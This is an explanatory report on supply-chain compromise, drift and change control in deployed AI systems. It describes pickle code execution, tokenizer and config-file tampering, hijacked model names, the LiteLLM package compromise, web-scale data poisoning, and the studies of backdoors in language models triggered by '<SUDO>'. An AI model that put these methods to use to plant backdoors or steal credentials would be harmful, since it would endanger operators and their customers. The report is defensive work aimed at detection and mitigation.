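# Supply-chain compromise, model drift and change control in deployed AI systems

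## What a deployed AI system is made of and how it can change

A deployed AI system is an AI model in everyday use, together with the data, software and outside services it needs to work. Most organisations don't make all of these themselves. They might rent one model, download another, install free software that strangers maintain, and connect them all to their own records. Anything the system depends on is a component, and its supply chain consists of these components and the people and companies that supply them.

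The operator, the organisation that runs the system, usually tests it before release and then relies on the result. An attacker can invalidate that result through a supply-chain compromise, which means tampering with a component the operator obtains from someone else. The system's behaviour can also shift without an attacker, because customers begin to ask different questions or a supplier replaces a part. Change control has to address both, using a set of rules by which the operator proposes, tests, approves, releases and, if necessary, reverses a change.

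### An insurer's claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer has an assistant for household claims on its website. A customer writes that a storm has taken tiles off the roof and asks whether the policy covers it. The insurer's software first looks for the relevant passages of the policy. It uses a small model that converts text into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The insurer ran all its policy documents through this model once and keeps the lists, with the documents, in a document store. The model now converts the customer's message, and the store returns the passages whose lists are most similar to the message's list.

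The software then combines the passages, the customer's message and a system prompt into a request. The system prompt is a page of standing instructions that the insurer's staff wrote, including one to send any claim above £5,000 to a human handler. A gateway library, a free software package for passing requests to AI companies, sends the request to a large language model. The library also holds the API keys, the secret strings that the AI company uses to identify a paying customer, so anyone who takes over the library can steal them. Before it drafts an answer, the model may call two outside tools: a weather archive, to check for a storm at that address, and a service that estimates repair costs.

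The language model is hosted, meaning that it runs on its provider's computers. The insurer reaches it only through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format in which one program sends requests to another. The model that indexes the documents is open-weight, meaning that its developer published it for anyone to download, and the insurer runs its own copy. Developers cannot recall such a model after release, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, describes as a risk. The insurer also benefits, because nobody can alter its copy remotely, but this rules out remote repairs too.

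### Weights, names and fingerprints

The insurer's download is mainly a file of weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Training adjusts the weights automatically, a little at a time, until the model does better on a large body of examples. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. Fine-tuning trains a finished checkpoint further on a smaller set of examples, such as old claims letters. It can change all the weights, or leave them unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter, as the widely used LoRA method does. An adapter works properly only with the exact checkpoint it was trained for.

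The model sits inside a harness, which includes the system prompt, the settings, the handling of memory and the connections to tools. The same weights can behave quite differently in a different harness. Our insurer runs its own harness, but some operators rent the harness as well as the model. OpenAI's *Changelog*, its public record of service changes, has an entry dated 10 September 2026 for a service in which OpenAI runs the harness for customers' agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. On 30 October the company changed the service's default way of condensing long conversations and warned that usage might go up.

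The insurer has no copy of the hosted model and identifies it only by the name it puts in each request. That name may be a snapshot, which is meant to stay fixed on one version, or an alias, which the provider may point to a different version. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes aliases that move automatically to each new stable Gemini model, and OpenAI updated the model behind its name "chat-latest" on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November. OpenAI's entries for those updates call "chat-latest" a snapshot, although it behaves as an alias, so a vendor's terms don't reliably show whether a name is fixed. The spelling of a name doesn't reliably show this either. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same format, is a snapshot. Any name can also stop working when the provider retires the model. OpenAI's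 *Deprecations* includes a notice of 2 June 2026 that three image models would leave the API on 1 December.

For files that the insurer holds, a cryptographic hash is a better identifier than a name. A hash is a short string that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different string, and with a sound method nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A digital signature ties the file to a publisher. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance co-signed by agencies from seven other countries, points out that hashes and signatures compare a file with what its source published, so they cannot reveal tampering that happened before publication.

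### The eight-nation list of components

That guidance, last updated on 5 March 2026, carries the names of cyber security and intelligence agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It lists six components: training data, model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (2026) combines infrastructure and hardware on its own page for the guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, leaving five headings. The claims assistant fits under them roughly as follows.

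| Component of the claims assistant | Heading in the guidance | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted language model | Model; third-party services | Its provider, at any time |
| Open-weight indexing model | Model | The insurer, by installing another version |
| Document store | Data; software | The insurer's staff, and anyone who can add a document |
| Gateway library | Software | Its maintainers, through each release that the insurer installs |
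| System prompt | None | The insurer's staff |
| Weather archive and repair-cost service | Third-party services | The companies that run them |

The hosted model fits under two headings and the system prompt under none, although changing one sentence in the prompt could stop the assistant from sending large claims to a human. The agencies wrote for all kinds of AI, and they refer users of language models and agents to more specific advice.

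### What an inspector can read

How much the insurer can learn by inspecting a listed component depends on what kind of component it is. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) separates "symbolic" from "trained" artifacts. Symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, set out behaviour in explicit logic, so a competent reader can work out what they will do. Trained artifacts, which are checkpoints and whatever derives from them, hold behaviour in learned numbers, and on this account inspection alone does not reveal that behaviour. For example, a reader could find a line added to the gateway library that copies the API keys to a stranger's server. In the indexing model, the same reader would find millions of numbers, none of which means anything by itself.

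The two researchers put prompt templates among the readable artifacts, but a reader learns less from a prompt than from ordinary code. Anyone can read the insurer's instruction about claims above £5,000 and see what the insurer asked for. Whether the assistant follows it depends on the model that interprets it, and the same sentence may work with one snapshot and fail with the next.

No one reads all the publicly available code either. Cesarano and Monperrus listed the jobs that software does in a complete AI system, from gathering training data to serving answers. They had a language model propose open-source projects for each job, and kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production. The resulting 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which are packages they name as necessary. Including the packages that those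 dependencies need, the total is 11,508. The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages behind them contain another 309 million, so nearly four-fifths of the roughly 392 million lines are in packages that the operator did not choose. At a thousand lines an hour and two thousand hours a year, one person would need about 196 years to read all of it.

I would not apply the total to any particular company. The insurer trains no models and would run only some of the 48 projects. For an organisation that ran them all, the count is probably too low, because the researchers did not trace the further dependencies of C and C++ components, and package managers do not list everything a program needs to run, such as graphics processor drivers.

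Early evidence suggests that inspecting a network's trained weights can reveal some hidden behaviour. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about other networks from their raw weights. They tested it on toy networks of about 2,000 weights each, including some with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For a standard kind of backdoor, the model detected 94% of the affected networks at a setting that also falsely flagged 20% of clean ones.

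*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested weight reading on a real but small language model with 270 million weights. A script compared each fine-tuned version with the original and summarized the differences on one page. A language model read that page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions and only 7 of 320 clean ones, but it flagged none of the 48 versions whose backdoor was in a LoRA adapter. When the page was instead based on running the original and the new version on six sample tasks, the same reader caught 46 of the 47 and 41 of the 48. Chance could explain the difference on the full versions but not on the adapters. The study did not test an attacker who knew the method. An operator with both sets of weights can therefore learn something from reading them, but has no reason yet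 to stop running tests, and an operator using a hosted model has no weights to read.

Measuring how much two checkpoints differ is even less useful, because two almost identical files may behave very differently. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of a small model directly. In one run it changed 1,023 weights, and the small model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 8.35% to 37.80%. In another it changed more than a million weights in the same part of the network, and the score rose by five percentage points.

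### Compromise, drift and authorised change

Every component in the table can change after the insurer has tested the assistant, and the right response depends on how the change came about. A compromise is a change that an attacker intends and that nobody with the right to approve it has approved. For example, an attacker might take over the gateway library and publish a release that steals keys, which the insurer then installs. Drift is a change in how well the system does its job without any decision by the operator. It may happen when customers start to claim for home batteries, which hardly existed when the insurer chose its test cases. An authorised change is one that somebody with the right to approve it has approved, such as a new sentence in the system prompt.

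*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, also treats maliciously modified data and data drift as separate risks. Data drift occurs when the inputs a system receives come to differ from those its makers built it on. The guidance includes a table of six stages in a system's life, which lists malicious data from the collection stage onward but drift only in the last two stages, deployment and operation.

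These labels describe where a change came from, and a change with a harmless origin can still do harm. Suppose the insurer's engineers install a better indexing model and forget to re-index the policy documents with it. The store now compares lists of numbers from two different models. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that a system with this kind of mismatch keeps answering without any obvious error. Because an authorised change caused the problem, looking for an intruder would waste the engineers' time.

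The case is harder when an employee who is allowed to edit the system prompt takes a bribe to change it so that the system pays a friend's false claims. The employee has the password, but the insurer did not approve this use of it, so the change counts as a compromise. It is not a supply-chain compromise, because the prompt came from the insurer itself.

### A provider's silent update

Suppose the provider of the hosted model improves it overnight without telling anyone, and the next morning the assistant is more generous about storm damage. This is not a compromise, because there is no attacker and the provider's managers approved the change. It resembles drift in that the insurer did not decide to change anything. But the provider changed the model deliberately, whereas in ordinary drift the model stays the same while the world changes.

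This division works only if we specify each time whose authority we mean. The provider authorised the update, but the insurer made no decision about it. The update is best called a provider-side change rather than drift, because it results from a decision that somebody can explain and perhaps undo. The insurer may have to detect it as it would detect drift, by monitoring what the assistant does, and cannot undo it alone. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an operator can roll back its own components but cannot restore a checkpoint that the provider has stopped serving.

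By putting an alias in its requests, the insurer accepted future replacements without having seen any of them. That may settle whether the provider was entitled to make the switch, but it gives the insurer no evidence that the new model handles claims as the old one did. With a snapshot, Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. The promise does not cover the serving infrastructure, which includes safety classifiers and the sampling logic that selects the model's output. Changes to that infrastructure occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and Anthropic says they are the most likely cause when a previously stable model begins to act differently.

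Customers may have to retest a system even when the supplier announces a change publicly. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI announced that it had fixed a fault in how the two models took in images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The model names stayed the same. An insurer that had tested its assistant on photographs of damaged roofs on 23 September would have had to test it again, even though the fix was very probably an improvement.

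## Harmful code in model files and software packages

The insurer's indexing model is mostly a long list of numbers, but the file that holds them may also contain instructions, and with some common formats the computer runs those instructions when it opens the file. Installing the software packages used with the model carries the same risk, because they contain code that somebody else wrote. Either way, an attacker can run a program inside the insurer's own systems, for example to steal passwords. The assistant's answers may stay the same, so testing them is unlikely to reveal the intrusion.

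### Why opening a model file can run a program

Most AI developers use the programming language Python. PyTorch, a widely used Python library for training and running models, has traditionally saved them with a Python module called pickle. Inside a running program, a model is a collection of objects: grids of numbers, their names and the structure that links them. Pickle saves this collection as a sequence of instructions for rebuilding it. To load the model, Python carries out the instructions in order.

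Some of these instructions call a named Python function with particular inputs. Ordinary models need this because Python recreates a grid of numbers by calling a function on its stored contents. But pickle by itself doesn't limit which functions a file can name. An attacker can add a call to a function that starts other programs, and Python will run it while the model loads. The attacker's program then has the same access as the user, which at the insurer might include the claims records.

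In February 2024, researchers disclosed that roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, contained harmful code, according to Cesarano and Monperrus.

One remedy is to restrict what pickle can do. PyTorch's weights_only loading mode blocks functions that are not on an approved list. A more thorough remedy is to use a format that stores no instructions. A safetensors file has a short header, which lists the name, shape and position of each grid, followed by the numbers. The loading program only has to copy the numbers into memory. The security blog Hive Security describes the format as unable to execute code by design. Safetensors does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because it stores harmful numbers the same way as any others.

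### Why scanners miss some files

Many published models still use pickle, and Hugging Face scans these files rather than banning them. In February 2025 the software security company ReversingLabs described two models on the site that the scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged as unsafe. Both contained code that would connect the user's computer to an outside machine and let someone there control it. The company named the technique nullifAI.

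The two files used an unusual compression format, which is probably why Picklescan did not flag them. The format also prevented PyTorch's standard loading command from opening them, so they posed little danger to ordinary users. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial of a new method.

The files were also damaged at a point after the harmful instructions. To test the effect of this damage, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle file that wrote a line of text to the disk, and a copy with a single error near the end. Picklescan gave a warning about the intact file. It checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so on the damaged copy it stopped with an error and did not report the function. Python ran each instruction as it read it, so it wrote the text before reaching the error and failing.

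Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of the company's report on 20 January 2025, and changed Picklescan to handle damaged files. But Picklescan still searches only for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so it can miss harmful code that uses other functions. Researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, had already found unlisted functions that could run code.

Scanners can also flag harmless files. ReversingLabs notes that Python code inside a pickle file is not always malicious, and recommends that developers document it and keep it separate from the model data.

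### Tokenizer and configuration files

A model on Hugging Face usually comes as a folder, with several small text files beside the weights. Converting the weights to safetensors does not protect these files, and two pieces of research from 2026 show how much an attacker can do with them.

One of the files belongs to the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers that a language model can process. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed table. The model's output is also a series of numbers, which the tokenizer turns back into text using the same table. Anyone with a copy of the table can edit it in a text editor.

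*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), published on 11 May by the security company HiddenLayer, describes attacks that change single entries in the tokenizer's table and leave the model's weights alone. One change rewrote every web address the model produced so that requests passed through an attacker's server. Another turned a harmless command that lists files into one that deletes a file. A third added a command to every tool call, and in a demonstration that command sent the machine's stored keys to an outside server. Each time, the model chose the right numbers, but the altered table converted them into harmful text.

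The method works on models distributed in the safetensors, ONNX and GGUF formats. Fine-tuning does not rebuild the table, so models derived from an altered copy inherit the change. According to ControlPlane's *Tampered Tokenizers*, HiddenLayer confirmed that no public scanner yet looked for this kind of tampering. NVIDIA, which also warns about editable tokenizer files, points out that a tokenizer should pair each piece of text with exactly one number, and that common software does not enforce this. Enforcing it would probably not have exposed Divyanshu's changes, since an altered entry can still be unique. Comparing the file's hash with the hash of the developer's original would expose them, if the operator has a trustworthy copy of that original.

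The damage depends on how the output is used. The insurer's indexing model produces no text, so these particular changes would not work on it, but an altered table could make it misread the word "storm" and retrieve the wrong passages. The risk is far greater for an agent that runs commands on a computer.

When Hugging Face's Transformers library loads a model, it reads a configuration file that lists the model's settings, such as its number of layers. A separate library setting, trust_remote_code, controls whether the library may run code that comes with a model. It is off by default, and many organisations rely on that. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a way around this setting. A configuration file could set an internal setting to the name of another folder on Hugging Face, and the library would download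 and run the code there without a warning.

The company reported the flaw on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face released a repaired version, 5.3.0, on 4 March. The release notes mentioned an unspecified security vulnerability among other small fixes. A formal public record, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), followed on 24 May, 81 days after the repair, and until then users had little reason to update quickly. Nearly three months after the repair, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

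Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months before the repair, but far fewer systems were open to attack. The flaw affected only users who had also installed an optional package called kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads in that period, and who then loaded a malicious model. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so even the smaller figure does not measure the number of users. Pluto Security demonstrated the attack with its own files and cites no real attack that used the flaw. It lists versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x as vulnerable, while INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version before 5.3.0. An operator that cannot determine which is correct should assume the wider range.

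PyTorch had a similar problem in April 2025, when researchers disclosed that a crafted file could run code even in weights_only mode. Pluto Security concludes that operators should treat loading a model as running a program, whatever the safety settings. It advises them to load models in an isolated process with no production passwords and no open connection to the internet. This would contain the damage from a harmful pickle or configuration file, but it would not stop a tampered tokenizer if the operator then passed the model's output to a system that could act on it.

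### Lookalike and abandoned names

Knowing what a file contains does not show who published it. An unknown publisher's copy of a popular model may be safe, and a harmful file may have the name users expect. An attacker who can use that name, or one close to it, may not need a sophisticated way to hide code.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an attack that required very little concealment. Somebody using the account name Open-OSS published a repository with the same name as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. It copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added instructions to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer found the repository on 7 May 2026, and Hugging Face removed it.

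The folder had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's analysis found that these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the folder, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The analysis therefore does not support Pluto Security's use of the downloads as proof of how far a crude attack can reach. Nobody knows how many people ran the script. A place on the trending list is also poor evidence that a model is genuine if an attacker can buy or generate popularity.

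An attacker can also take over a name that used to be genuine. Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name followed by its model name. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described how, after the owner deletes the account, anyone can register the account name again and upload a different model under the old model name. Any software that still uses the old name would then download the new owner's files. Anvilogic's *Namespace Recycling Leaves Thousands of AI Projects Vulnerable* (2025) explains that automated systems often rely on the name without checking who owns it now.

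A model that moves to a new account carries a similar risk. Hugging Face normally redirects requests from the old name to the new one, but SC Media reports that the redirect stops once somebody else registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same name. An engineer may notice a deletion because software that requests the model gets an error until an attacker uploads a replacement, but a transfer may cause no such interruption.

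Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects vulnerable to this attack, as well as models in the catalogues of two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Its researchers registered some of the abandoned names and uploaded models containing test code under them. SecurityWeek reports that when Vertex AI deployed one of these models, the researchers gained access to the environment running it. They also demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's service.

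OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* recommends requesting an exact version as well as a name, and keeping copies in storage the operator controls. Hugging Face gives every saved version of a folder its own hash. If the insurer's software requests a version by its hash, someone who has since taken over the name cannot supply different files, and the download fails instead.

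### How flagged models spread

Researchers can also use the model names in public code to trace where a suspect model has gone. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) started with 16,977 models that a security database connected to Hugging Face had flagged by January 2026. The study searched for their exact names in code on GitHub. It also looked for packages built from that code, models whose descriptions named a flagged model as their starting point, and applications on Hugging Face that referred to one.

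| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 references in 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages from 111 projects |
| Derived models | 136 | 419 derived models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

The database had flagged one model, which judges whether text is positive or negative, for code that could run when a user loaded its pickle file. The model appeared in 449 GitHub projects and 82 applications. Other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to safetensors. Someone who uses one of those applications could easily miss a warning on the original model's page.

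These counts measure possible exposure. The researchers did not run the software, so they cannot say how often a program loaded a flagged model, and a flag does not prove malicious intent. The most referenced model is a tiny one from Hugging Face that developers use mainly for automated tests. However, the search could not detect private code or names that a program assembles while running, so the researchers consider their counts a lower bound.

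They also examined how the models were used in 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, excluding test files. None of the recurring patterns they found included a check of the model's hash or publisher. Where the code set a condition for loading a model, it was a practical one, such as whether a saved copy already existed.

For a narrower group of models and loading libraries, they checked whether the way the code loaded a model could trigger the specific problem the database had flagged. They found 553 places where it could. In 533 of them, the problem was code in the saved file; 272 used loading commands with no safeguard, and 261 left out or switched off an available one. Some of the 261 may be safer than they look, because PyTorch has used its restricted mode by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Whether a line of code that doesn't mention the setting is dangerous depends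 on which version of PyTorch runs it.

Developers know that loading saved files can be unsafe. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, analysed a sample of 753 security discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub and found that this was among the most frequent issues. The study also describes an attack on Ultralytics, an image-recognition package. Without needing to touch a model, the attackers tampered with the package and published releases that secretly mined cryptocurrency.

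### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is the kind of gateway library the insurer uses to send requests to its hosted model. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two harmful releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install packages.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that developers run to find known weaknesses in their software. According to Akamai (2026), they had exploited a badly configured automatic process in Trivy's GitHub project to steal an access token, a string that works like a password. Reports emerged about three weeks later, on 19 March, that they had used the token to compromise Trivy itself.

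LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes each release, ran Trivy as a security check. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), a written account for users by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains how this exposed the publishing credentials. The build system did not fix which version of Trivy it used, so it ran a compromised one. Every step shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets that only the publishing step needed. Those secrets included a long-lived PyPI token that let anyone who held it publish a release under LiteLLM's name.

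LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers apparently uploaded their releases directly to PyPI, bypassing the company's own publishing process. The package on PyPI contained malicious code that was not in the public source on GitHub, so reading all of that source would not have revealed the attack.

The added code searched the victim's machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys that administrators use to log in to servers, and anything else stored in the program's environment. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Willison (2026) explained the same day, in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to run the code. In version 1.82.7, it ran only when a program loaded the package.

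The official accounts disagree about how long the releases were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which stops further downloads. PyPI's figure fits the download data better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two releases, and it estimates that users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute across all versions. At that rate, 40 minutes would produce about 68,000 installations of all versions combined, well below the download count for the two harmful releases alone.

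Whether users received a harmful release depended largely on how they installed the package. Those who installed LiteLLM during those hours without specifying a version got one. So did some people who had never chosen LiteLLM, because another package they used, such as a framework for building agents, installed it for them. Users of the company's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were not affected because the image specified exact versions. Customers of the company's hosted service were not affected either.

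Nobody has published a firm count of the victims. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives figures of more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated software pipelines. These figures need checking, and an organisation that installed a harmful release did not necessarily lose data.

Stolen publishing tokens helped the attack spread. If a victim's machine holds a token for another package, the attackers can publish a harmful release of that package too and collect more tokens from its users. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces one campaign from Trivy through JavaScript packages and another security scanner to LiteLLM. The campaign reached Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, on 27 March.

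### Why a gateway library is a valuable target

A compromised gateway library gives an attacker much more than a compromised program that only resizes images. An organisation that uses several AI companies may keep an API key for each of them in its gateway library, and an attacker who steals a key can run up charges on the owner's account. The library also tends to run on servers that hold credentials for databases and cloud storage, because the application around it needs them.

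Every request and answer also passes through the library. At the insurer, the requests contain customers' names, addresses and descriptions of their losses. The harmful releases of March 2026 took credentials, but malicious code in the library could also copy the conversations or change the answers. The insurer's tests of the hosted model might not detect this, especially if they don't go through the library.

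LiteLLM also attracts attackers because it is widely used, with more than 95 million downloads a month according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog. Attackers have continued to target packages of this kind. In May 2026 they published a harmful release of the Python package for Mistral, a French AI company, in an attack that also affected more than 170 JavaScript packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using the package. However, attackers compromised LiteLLM's own release system again on 21 October, as Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) report in *Contained*.

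### How soon to install a new release

PyPI estimates from download numbers that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were simply fetching the newest version. It advises developers to use a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package an application needs. The installer then rejects anything else. But an engineer who created a lock file during the attack on 24 March could have recorded the hash of a harmful release as the correct one.

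PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any release younger than, say, three days. This would have kept out both harmful LiteLLM releases and the Telnyx ones, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes. A cooldown works only if somebody else finds the problem before it ends. In the LiteLLM case, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how FutureSearch made the first of the 13 reports PyPI received.

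Waiting also delays repairs. PyPI addresses this by combining the cooldown with a tool that checks for known vulnerabilities and lets security updates through at once. This works only if someone has labelled the update as a security fix. Such a tool would have missed the Transformers fix for 81 days after Hugging Face released it, because the flaw had no public record. A three-day cooldown would have left the insurer exposed to the flaw for three days after the repair, compared with nearly three months if nobody had reviewed its lock file until a formal warning appeared.

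## Poisoned training data and backdoored models

An attacker who cannot hide code in a model file can try to change what the model learns instead. Suppose the insurer replaces its hosted language model with an open-weight one and lets it recommend which claims to pay. The model does well on every test claim but recommends payment whenever a message mentions a copper weathervane. The file contains no harmful program. The rule exists only in the weights, and the insurer's staff have no reason to test for it.

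### Data poisoning, model poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker may never touch the model, because its developer unknowingly trains it on the bad data. In model poisoning, the attacker has the model and trains the harmful behaviour into it or edits the weights before passing it on. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses "model poisoning" more broadly, for any hidden behaviour that an attacker embeds in the weights during training.

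Either method can produce a backdoor, which needs a trigger, but poisoning can also change a model's behaviour without a trigger. For example, poisoned data might make a model favour one car maker in every conversation. An attacker who adds such data slowly can make the change look like drift.

A code scanner such as Picklescan cannot find this kind of behaviour, because a backdoored model does not need to call a dangerous function. The software that runs the model does the same multiplication and addition whether or not the trigger is present. Microsoft recommends malware scanning for tampered code but treats tampered weights as a separate problem.

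### How poison gets into web-scale datasets

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker can get poisoned data into a training set. One is split-view poisoning. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the images from the original sites. An attacker can change what is at those addresses after the list is compiled, by buying domain names that their owners have let expire. The researchers bought some of these domains to count how many people still downloaded the collections, but they put no images on them. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images.

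They then simulated an attack on their own copy by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, and training a model on the result. The attack succeeded 60% of the time when the aim was to make the model mislabel one chosen picture, and more than 90% of the time when the aim was to make a safety filter classify the picture as indecent.

Frontrunning poisoning exploits datasets that copy a website at predictable times. When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia, it saved a copy of its English articles on the 1st and 20th of each month, in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the saved copy would keep the edit even though volunteers usually undo vandalism on the live page within minutes.

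Checking each image against a published hash prevents split-view poisoning, but it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. The maintainers of six of the datasets added these checks after the researchers contacted them. Neither hashes nor a signature on the dataset can reveal poisoning that happened before they were created. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested saving articles in random order, or waiting long enough for volunteers to correct them. They also searched two image collections for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison them, and found no malicious case.

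Language models learn mostly from text that automated programs collect from the open web, and an attacker may only need to post comments to poison it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a poisoned comment would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In their own copies of the pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones. About 72% of the poisoned comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that remove poor or non-English text.

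Multiplying the three figures gives a page picked at random about a 0.13% chance of success. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which some 6,500 would have comments. A program could post that many comments, but some websites would block it. The estimate also relies on one publicly documented set of filters, and commercial developers' filters may let through more pages or fewer.

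### The 250-document study

Graf and colleagues took the target of 250 from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. In that study, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. Some of the smaller models received half or double the standard amount per weight.

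The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger `<SUDO>`, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so gibberish scores high. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

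The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the attack needed. A larger training set dilutes the poisoned documents, but larger models learn more from each example, and in these experiments the two effects roughly cancelled out. If that continues, larger training sets will make poisoning easier, because the attacker needs the same number of documents and has more places to put them. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's group that an attacker could have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which is far more than 250 articles.

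The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples they needed. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer English questions in German after a trigger. This worked more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

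The largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion weights, so the claim that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough at any scale is an extrapolation. It is also unclear whether 250 web comments would have the same effect as 250 documents, because the comments that Graf and colleagues tested averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents in the 2025 study.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

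A more serious objection is that the 250-document result covers only backdoors that make a model output gibberish, a behaviour that is simple to teach, easy to notice and of limited use to an attacker. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, the first stage of training. Commercial developers then train the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and this later training might remove a backdoor.

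In one of their own tests, the researchers gave a model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Training the model to answer German questions in English then removed the backdoor almost completely. This was an easy test for the defender because the extra training targeted exactly the behaviour that the backdoor produced.

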